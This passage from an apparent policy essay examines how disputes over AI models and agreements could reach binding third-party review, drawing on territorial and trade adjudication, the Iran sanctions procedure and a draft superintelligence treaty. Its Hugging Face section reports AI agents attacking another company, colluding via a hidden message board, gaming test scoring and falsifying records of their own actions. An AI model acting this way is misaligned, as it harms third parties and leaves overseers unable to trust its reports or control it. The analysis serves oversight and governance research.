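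A law can require a company to admit an examiner, but the company still chooses how fully to answer, what to mark as confidential and when to go to court, as Bonta's dispute over subpoenas shows. Regulators therefore benefit from a company's willing cooperation even when they can compel access.

Legislators can require developers to follow a reviewer's findings. They could require the same of government officials, but have been reluctant to do so. The European Commission may disregard its scientific panel, and California's officials could order a shutdown against the advice of every licensed verifier. A developer could challenge either of them in court, but neither the EU's act nor the California proposal, as described, gives the experts a way to force officials to act on a model the experts consider dangerous.

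## What makes parties send a dispute to a third party?

Experts who cannot force officials to act also cannot decide a dispute that nobody sends them. A referral can happen in four ways.

- **Joint consent:** the parties already disagree, and both agree to hand the question over, as the United States and Canada did with their boundary in the Gulf of Maine.
- **One party's demand:** the parties agreed earlier that either could refer future disputes, so one can start a case the other does not want. Nicaragua did this to the United States in 1984.
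- **An automatic trigger:** review starts when a specified event occurs, such as a model crossing a capability threshold or a company missing a deadline.
- **An outsider's complaint:** someone who did not sign the agreement starts the case. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government, although only states signed the treaty.

When review requires both sides' consent, either side can refuse after it has seen the evidence and guessed how a ruling would go. A party that accepts a clause letting the other side demand review, or a trigger that starts review automatically, gives up that choice before it knows what the dispute will be about.

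### Why a leader might prefer a judge

Like Guzman, Allee and Huth (2006) argue in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* that leaders who expect voters to punish a voluntary concession look for "political cover" in a court's ruling. They tested this on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. Governments turned to a court or an arbitrator in only 30 of those rounds, or about 2%. Allee and Huth estimated the effects of several domestic conditions together and found that leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public.

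These estimates rest on only 30 referrals, so a few unusual cases could change them noticeably. Referrals are also rare, so even a condition that doubled the chance of governments going to court would raise it only from 2% to 4% per round.

Parties rarely refer disputes for a binding ruling, although earlier research suggests that such rulings are very good at ending disputes. Gent and Shannon (2011), in *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, attribute this to parties' wish to keep decision control, the ability to turn down a settlement they dislike. In their study of attempts to settle claims to territory, sea areas and rivers, states kept control when the issue was important to them or when they had other ways to get what they wanted.

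Importance seems to push states towards court in one study and away from it in the other, which may be because the studies measure different kinds of importance. A strip of desert can matter enormously to voters but be worth little to the state, so a leader has good reason to want political cover and little reason to fear losing. Losing a strait that the navy depends on would do the state more harm.

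Gent and Shannon (2014) model arbitration as part of bargaining between states that could go to war, and conclude that states seek and obey a ruling only if they expect it to reflect their relative strength. For example, suppose two states dispute land worth 100, the stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side 10. The stronger state expects 60 from fighting and the weaker expects 20, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80. If the judges are likely to award the stronger state 70, both states can accept going to court. If the judges are likely to split the land equally, the stronger state refuses. The record of compliance with territorial rulings fitted their theory.

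A developer that doesn't agree to review will usually release the model anyway. The less it would lose by doing so, the more favourable a panel has to look before the developer will consent to one.

### Who uses a right to sue

Members of the World Trade Organization have accepted its dispute procedure in advance, so one government can start a case without the other's consent. In *Why Adjudicate?* (2012), the political scientist Christina Davis finds that democracies are the most frequent complainants and defendants in trade disputes. She attributes this to domestic accountability, since exporters and legislators press a government to act and a public lawsuit shows them that it is acting. A lawsuit also shows the other government that the complaint is serious, which can produce a better settlement.

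Davis also examined barriers to American exports, including many that the United States never litigated. The United States got better results on the barriers it took to formal dispute settlement than on those it only negotiated over. This comparison is more informative than a list of court victories, although officials may have litigated the complaints they already expected to win.

Domestic audiences matter in both territorial and trade disputes, but for different reasons. In Allee and Huth's account, a leader wants an excuse for giving way, while in Davis's, a trade minister wants to be seen putting up a fight. An AI company's chief executive could have either motive. The executive might use a binding ruling to justify a costly delay to investors, or might challenge an evaluator's finding to reassure them.

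A dispute can also reach a tribunal because the rules are hard to understand. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2014) distinguish this explanation from the political one. If tribunals mainly clarify rules, complex disputes should reach a first ruling and end there, because the parties then know what the rules mean. If domestic politics drives escalation, disputes backed by powerful interests should escalate more often and be harder to resolve. A disagreement about whether a test's answers leaked could follow the first pattern, but one that delays a flagship model probably would not.

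Democracy and relative power often stay the same throughout a territorial claim, as *Dynamics of Settlement Failure and Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes* points out, so they do not explain why a dispute goes to court in one year and not another. *Law, Settlement Failure, and the Timing of Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes* (McDowell 2018) finds that failed settlement attempts predict proposals to litigate. Clear legal arguments do not predict such proposals on their own, but they strengthen the effect of failed talks. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern. It sued the Pentagon after months of failed negotiation but did not sue over Fable 5, where talks were making progress.

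### The disputes that never arrive

Many of the easier disputes end before they reach a tribunal, so those that do reach one are not a fair sample of all disputes. *Bringing Law to the Table* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2013) examined all negotiated settlements of territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000. States with a strong legal advantage were more likely to get favourable terms, so the law affected these outcomes without a judge ruling on it.

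When balanced disputes are more likely than clear ones to reach a panel, the panel's record can misrepresent disputes as a whole. Suppose, hypothetically, that evaluators and developers have 100 disputes. The evaluator is clearly right in 60, the developer is clearly right in 20, and the evidence is evenly balanced in the other 20. If 5% of the clear disputes and half of the balanced ones go to a panel, it hears 14 cases, 10 of them balanced. If it decides every clear case correctly and splits the balanced ones equally, evaluators win 8 of the 14, or 57%. They would have won 70% if the panel had heard all 100. Someone who looked only at the panel's record would underrate the evaluators and conclude that most safety disputes are close.

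Because of the same selection, states' compliance with territorial rulings is poor evidence of what would happen if a law forced every dispute into arbitration, including those that powerful parties had kept out.

### The Iran deal: a deadline in place of a judge

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran made the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the European Union as coordinator. Any of these states could start the dispute procedure on its own, but no stage of it produced a binding ruling on who was right.

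| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's own members, tries to resolve it | 15 days |
| Further review | Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both | 15 days |
| Last attempt | The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| Notification | An unsatisfied complainant tells the UN Security Council | The complainant's choice |
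| Vote | The Council votes on whether to keep UN sanctions lifted | 30 days |

The members could extend the first two periods by consensus. Without extensions, a complaint could bring back the sanctions in about 65 days.

The advisory board was the only neutral element. Either side could ask for it to be set up, and each would name one member, with a third member who was independent. But the board's opinion was not binding. If the complainant itself considered the problem unresolved and judged it to be "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out its own obligations, notify the Security Council, or do both.

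The power of the procedure came from the wording of the final vote. Imposing sanctions normally takes nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under the deal, the Council had to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it passed nothing within 30 days, the old sanctions returned. Britain, France or the United States could therefore complain and then veto the only resolution that would stop the penalty, while Russia and China had nothing to veto. (Germany could complain too, but it would have needed help from others in the Council.)

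Iran formally had the same right to complain. But after the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, notifying the Council would have hurt Iran by bringing back UN sanctions against it. Iran's practical remedy was to stop complying with the deal, which it began to do in 2019.

The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, mostly because they thought a state outside the deal could no longer invoke the procedure. The US government declared that the sanctions had returned, but most governments ignored the declaration, and no tribunal existed to decide who counted as a participant.

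Britain, France and Germany had opened a complaint of their own that January over Iran's nuclear activities. The EU's coordinator announced more time for talks, and the complaint went no further. The three governments kept the threat of notification for another five years, but it was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. They offered to delay the return of UN sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors resume their work, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and reopened talks with Washington. No agreement followed. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got 4 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions, so it failed without anyone needing a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a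 six-month delay also got only 4 votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

A neutral panel would probably have found Iran in breach, because Iran had enriched uranium to 60% and the deal's limit was 3.67%. The panel would also have had to decide the much harder question of whether the earlier American withdrawal excused Iran. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not completed its procedure, and nobody had authority to rule on that objection either.

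The European governments got the outcome they wanted by starting a countdown to renewed sanctions that nobody could stop without their consent. But they could use the threat only once. After the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister said an inspection arrangement agreed earlier that month no longer applied.

### Hugging Face: outsiders come in by invitation

OpenAI had no comparable obligation when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were.

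*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail from OpenAI, and that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman asked for a transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. OpenAI promised a review with external advisers and a public technical report. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the injured party, met OpenAI executives and asked for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

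On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and Greenblatt investigate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives no reason for the invitation, so its motives are partly guesswork. Public pressure is an obvious possibility. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, while the law on AI agents is unclear. An outside report could make OpenAI's account more believable to investors and officials at a time when they were less likely than usual to take its word. If that was the motive, this is an example of joint consent, because METR had no right to demand entry and OpenAI agreed because it had something to gain.

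### What the investigators could find out

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the terms of the investigation developed. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July.

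The return visits made a large difference. At first the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The team also received the board's contents and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

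They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. Some practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and the team found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

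About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators could not run it because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators read the transcripts with help from AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Some of the facts most awkward for the company fell outside this scope. According to OpenAI's own account, an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen.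 OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the outside team did not examine how the company missed the warning.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The team said that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. An investigator that relies on developers to invite it back has a reason to be tactful that a court does not have.

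The team could not order OpenAI to keep the research model shut down, delay training or compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI itself decided to pause some training, isolate test environments more strictly and require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and during tests in which they use tools. One new rule works like an automatic trigger. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Everyone involved in that decision works for OpenAI.

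The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. Neither was part of the Hugging Face investigation. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggests a law requiring outside investigation of any incident above a set level of severity. Investigations would then begin automatically, without needing OpenAI's consent, but if the law required only an investigation, somebody else would still have to decide the remedy.

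### One contested evaluation, four routes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. On 8 February, an outside evaluator reports that the model can carry out a network attack serious enough to cross a threshold in the developer's policy. The developer replies that the test gave the model part of the answer. A technical panel could give a binding ruling 30 days after receiving the case.

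| Route | Who can start review | Who can block it | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint consent | Both sides together | Either side, by refusing | Released on 1 March unless the company agrees to wait |
| One party's demand | The evaluator or the company | Neither, though one can argue that the clause does not apply | Depends on the contract; released on 1 March if it is silent |
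| Automatic trigger | Nobody needs to; the score starts it | Whoever controls the score or the threshold | Usually held, if the trigger includes a pause |
| Outsider's complaint | A customer, employee or other person with standing | A court or panel, by rejecting the complaint | Released unless someone orders a pause |

If both sides must consent to review, the company already knows what the evaluator found and can estimate its chance of losing. It might agree if it has good evidence of the leak. It could also agree to review of only a narrow question, such as whether the leak occurred, and not whether the model is dangerous. Two weeks of bargaining over the terms would delay the ruling until 24 March, more than three weeks after release.

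With a demand clause, the evaluator could refer the case on 8 February without the company's consent and have a ruling by 10 March. Without a rule on interim measures, the company could still sell the model for nine days before the panel decided. Transluce's contract with OpenAI gives it no right to refer a dispute this way and keeps complaints inside OpenAI.

An automatic trigger for third-party review means the evaluator doesn't have to accuse the company, which matters if the evaluator hopes to work there again. But someone has to determine whether the triggering event has happened. If only the company's tests count, the evaluator's report can't trigger a review. If the threshold has no number, the two sides could argue over whether it was met before they get to the safety dispute itself. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the leading companies'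 safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority, so these problems could be common.

An outsider's complaint does not depend on the company's goodwill. For example, a bank worried about the attack might ask a court to stop the release. But the bank would first have to know about the evaluator's report, which could be confidential, and the court would have to accept that the bank had a right to sue. A competitor might also complain just to delay a rival. An outsider's case is likely to come after the harm, as California's lawsuit over Hugging Face did.

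The interim rule, which determines whether the model can be sold before the panel decides, can matter as much as the route. Suppose each day of delay costs the company $5 million, and the contract holds the model back until the panel rules. A delay from 1 March to 10 March would cost the company $45 million even if it were certain to win. It would be better off making any concession that cost less than that, such as adding a safeguard it thought unnecessary, if the evaluator withdrew the case in return. If the model can go on sale in the meantime, the company loses nothing by waiting, and the evaluator has much less to bargain with. In either case, the interim rule could lead the parties to settle before the panel had looked at whether the test leaked.

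## What would an international AI agreement let an outside body rule on?

The developer and the evaluator in that example could put an interim rule in their contract and ask a court to enforce it. Two governments that disagree about an AI model have no court that both must obey, so a treaty would have to create the body that rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

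The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could enter.

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor data centres and test models.

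### From a complaint to a ruling

Article XI of the draft lets any member state raise a concern about another's compliance or about an ambiguous situation. Whistleblowers can send evidence to the technical body, but only states can start a dispute.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the concern | The accused state | 36 hours | Nobody |
| Explaining | The accused state | 5 days | Nobody |
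| Compiling documents, holding closed technical sessions, recommending a solution | The technical body, if the Council asks | None | The United States or China |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Inspectors whom both the accuser and the accused have approved | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision | The United States or China |
| Ruling on whether there was a violation | The Council | None | The United States or China |

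If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities or make it give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include hacking a data centre, seizing its chips or bombing it.

Scher and colleagues hope that this timetable is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state, so the Council can take as long as it likes. The draft's assumptions imply that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days. If the accused state took all five days to explain itself, the Council would have about a week to order an inspection and rule before the run finished.

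Article XII allows any member government to take protective actions on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, as long as the action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The government must publish its target and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires, and that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. Their position is realistic, but it lets the attacking state decide whether its own evidence is credible, and any ruling that the evidence was poor would come after the attack had destroyed the data centre.

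Another clause treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. The Council therefore doesn't have to prove intent, which would be very difficult, but a company that miscounted its operations would be in the same legal position as one that was racing to build superintelligence in secret.

### Is the Council a neutral third party?

The Council is not an outside body in disputes between its own members. It takes its "proactive" decisions by consensus, which presumably includes finding a violation, and the draft makes no exception for a member that is itself accused. If China suspected a secret American training run, the United States could block the inspection, the finding and the remedy. Article XI gives these two governments a place to negotiate, with technical staff to help.

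Other states would face something much closer to binding review. If Brazil accused France, the United States and China could together order France to surrender its chips, though neither is a party to the dispute. Both would have a stake in the outcome, because they lead the industry in which French companies compete. Because both must agree, France would have some protection against a ruling that served only one of them, but not against their shared interest in keeping other countries behind.

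The technical body is not very independent either. The Council appoints its head for four years, can recall them at any time, and controls the budget. The head can act alone to change the computing limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The technical body can also order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome" abilities in a model during training, but either Council member can veto the order.

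Scher and colleagues defend this design by arguing that an agreement needs both powers and that a small Council can act quickly. They are probably right that neither power would join an agreement it could not control. But forums with only two members have a discouraging record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their treaty on missile defences. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and complained that its location broke the treaty. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989. The commission could not settle the question without Soviet agreement, but the two sides kept talking and neither attacked the other over it.

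If a government declares a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the run cannot start without written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A disagreement between the two therefore blocks a proposed run, but it also blocks punishment for an alleged violation. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, sanctions for violations returned by default.

### What the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention

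The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main model for Article XI. Scher and colleagues borrow its requests for clarification, its council with power to recommend remedies, and its challenge inspections. They cut the time for answering a request from ten days to five because software developments spread quickly.

The draft also reverses the convention's rule on who can stop an inspection. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority of its council votes to stop it, while the draft requires every Council member to agree before one can go ahead. The United States or China could therefore refuse an inspection that the convention would force it to accept. The draft also says no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council raises the limit.

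The convention encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice when both sides consent, but Article XI of the draft does not mention the Court. The draft is also harder to leave. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, rather than the convention's 90 days, and must remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states can still attack it if they have evidence that it is building superintelligence.

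Together, the changes make it harder to check a suspicion about a great power and easier to act on one. That seems backwards, because a government that cannot get an inspection has to rely on its own spies, and under this agreement a mistake could start a war. However, no state has ever used the convention's challenge inspections, so Scher and colleagues may not have given up much. Their agreement also depends more on permanent monitoring of data centres, which should leave fewer suspicions to investigate.

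### Which facts could an outside body establish?

Research on verification has focused on chips, since a large training run needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking the activities a state declares and checking that it has no undeclared ones. It describes six largely separate ways to do this: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also examines how a government could be sure the model it tests is the one its rival uses.

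| Question | How to check | Main source of error | What the host reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a declared site have? | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Chips that never reached the site | The site's location and size |
| Are there undeclared sites? | Sales records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers | Small or scattered clusters | Commercial records |
| Did known chips carry out a banned run? | Repeat samples of the declared work, measure power, limit data flow between chips | Disguised work, or training spread over many sites | Code and data, unless both sides trust the computers that do the checking |
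| Is this the right model? | Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved | Government hackers may defeat the hardware | Very little, unless the hardware fails |
| Is the model dangerous? | Capability tests | Tests that miss an ability or exaggerate it | Access to the model, and possibly a working method of attack |

Counting declared chips is the easiest task and could start immediately. Hidden chips are easier to find when more of them are in one place. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, which could finish a banned training run in 12 days, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

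For a known data centre, an outside body could use compute accounting, which means adding up all the work the chips could have done and subtracting the work it has verified. The total is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each can do per second at full speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the time in seconds. The draft's assumptions for an H100 are an r of about 2 × 10^15 and a u of one half.

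For example, 10,000 such chips could do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the outside body verifies that 95% of these were harmless, the remaining 5% is about 1.3 × 10^24, which is enough for a banned run. The body has to verify just over 96% to rule out a banned run, and 99.96% to rule out an unapproved run above the lower limit of 10^22. Even if it verifies 99% of the work every month, the unverified part adds up to about 3 × 10^24 operations over a year, three times the amount needed for a banned run.

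Accuracy like that will take better technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the chip-based methods and the external devices until research advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, but they work only if somebody involved tells the truth or fails to lie convincingly. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so a state may have to choose between admitting more inspectors now and waiting years for devices that reveal less.

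The draft takes the first option. Before a medium-sized training run, a state must give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. The draft promises to protect trade and state secrets, but it also provides that the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". What inspectors learned about a French model would therefore go to Washington and Beijing, and what they learned in an American data centre would go to Beijing. This would make d, the cost of disclosure in the earlier inequality, very large for almost any state with an AI industry.

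### Why computing power is easier to judge than danger

Two honest experts with the same accurate records should reach similar totals for the computing power a training run used. They could easily disagree about what the resulting model can do, because that depends on choices such as how to score cheating. A finding about ability can also go out of date without any change to the model, because somebody may discover a better way to prompt it.

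An inspector can also count operations during training, so an agreement can stop a run before it reaches the limit. A capability test needs a trained model, which may already be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no tribunal could safely test for that.

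Countries can still dispute whether someone has exceeded a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that such caps prevent arguments about wording. In the 1980s, the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. Many seismologists disagreed, because the explosion size implied by a tremor depends on the surrounding rock. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, and two years later the governments agreed on stricter verification. Because the dispute was about geology, better measurements could narrow it, and the two governments handled it without a judge.

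Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. The draft therefore restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and the technical body has to decide which research that covers. Its decision would be as open to dispute as any about a model's abilities. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that even perfect proof that a state has obeyed a technical rule does not show that the rule makes anybody safer.

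### What governments have accepted so far

Actual agreements delegate much less than the draft would. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Under its Article 29, governments that disagree about what the convention means or how to apply it must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. They can ask the conference of member states to help them reach a friendly settlement, but it cannot impose one. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

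The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's risks and benefits. Their mandate covers only non-military AI, and their main report must not prescribe policy. They have no power to inspect a data centre or hear a complaint. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026.

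In September 2026, China and the United States held what the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describes as a first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one to AI.

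In a speech on 10 November quoted by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. A week later, with the November round of talks still to come, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

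Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements after the meeting did not include this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. If they disagree about that, they can only discuss it with each other.

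Alerts sent through the incident channel could soon raise questions of fact. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital's network and Washington called it an accident, investigators with the agent's transcripts might be able to tell whether anybody had instructed it to attack, much as METR's team did with the Hugging Face incident. The announced arrangements would let Washington send its explanation promptly, but nobody else could use them to check it.

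Scher and colleagues outline gradual steps toward their treaty, with secure communication channels coming well before any limits on training. By that measure, the dialogue is a reasonable early step. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Would fear of catastrophe be enough?

Scher and colleagues argue that governments would accept severe limits if they understood the danger. They say that losing control of superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever won the race to build it, so a lead would be worth nothing, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should make leaders act. Baker and colleagues argue more modestly that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or clear experimental evidence could change minds quickly. They cite the rapid international cooperation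 after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The main counterargument is AI's military value. China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, according to an Atlantic Council analyst quoted by VOA. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so a freeze would require the United States to give up its lead and China its chance of taking it.

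Trump has spoken both for and against regulation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. VOA quotes a statement in which he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap thousands of nuclear weapons despite their military value, because each could check that the other was doing the same. Better verification could make similar limits on AI possible. Fear of nuclear war also led the two governments to set up a hotline and ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but neither agreement gave an outsider authority to settle disputes. Guzman's theory predicts this for agreements with such high stakes. A frightened government might agree to stop training AI models and to admit inspectors,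 but still refuse to let anyone else decide whether it had broken the agreement.

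## Which rules make binding review easier to accept?

A government might let outsiders count its chips even if it won't let them judge whether it has broken an AI agreement. In the earlier inequality, a party accepts review if B > pL + d, and the agreement's drafters have some control over the drawbacks on the right-hand side. They can limit the reviewer to defined facts, agree on standards in advance, choose the reviewer jointly, protect secrets, and set deadlines with a right to leave. These concessions make parties more likely to sign, but they all take some protection away from the public.

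### A narrow question for an expert

Limiting review to defined facts lowers L, the loss from obeying an adverse ruling, because a party knows the most it can lose. The clearest example is expert determination, in which two companies agree in a contract that a specialist will settle one kind of disagreement, such as the value of shares or the size of an oil field. The specialist investigates, often without a hearing, and the contract makes the answer binding. Arbitration is more like a private trial. English law treats the two as follows.

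| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question | One technical or financial fact | Any dispute under the contract, including who broke it and what they owe |
| Evidence | The expert can investigate alone and rely on personal knowledge | Both sides get a fair chance to answer the evidence and arguments |
| Honest mistakes | The answer normally stands if the expert answered the right question | The award normally stands, though courts can correct serious unfairness and some legal errors |
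| Enforcement | The winner sues for breach of contract | Courts in more than 170 countries enforce awards under a 1958 treaty |
| Suing the decision-maker | Possible for negligence, unless the contract rules it out | Possible only for bad faith |

Suppose the parties asked an expert only whether GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden answers during METR's test. If the transcripts showed that the model had also tried to copy itself to another computer, the expert would have no authority to rule on that.

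Meta's Oversight Board has a similarly narrow power over a technology company. The Board, which began work in 2020, hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the Board's decision to remove or restore a post unless doing so would break the law. When the Board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to reply publicly.

In June 2023, Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also made a nonbinding recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend his accounts.

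Meta has generally obeyed the Oversight Board's binding rulings, but they cover very little. In 2023, users sent the Board about 400,000 appeals, and it decided just over 50 cases. Its advice reaches further. By late 2025, it had made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta reported acting on about three quarters of them, including some still in progress. That is a respectable record for advice, although Meta could choose the recommendations it found easiest. Meta also writes the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025, it loosened its policy on hateful conduct and ended its American fact-checking programme, and the Board could only criticise Meta afterwards for acting hastily.

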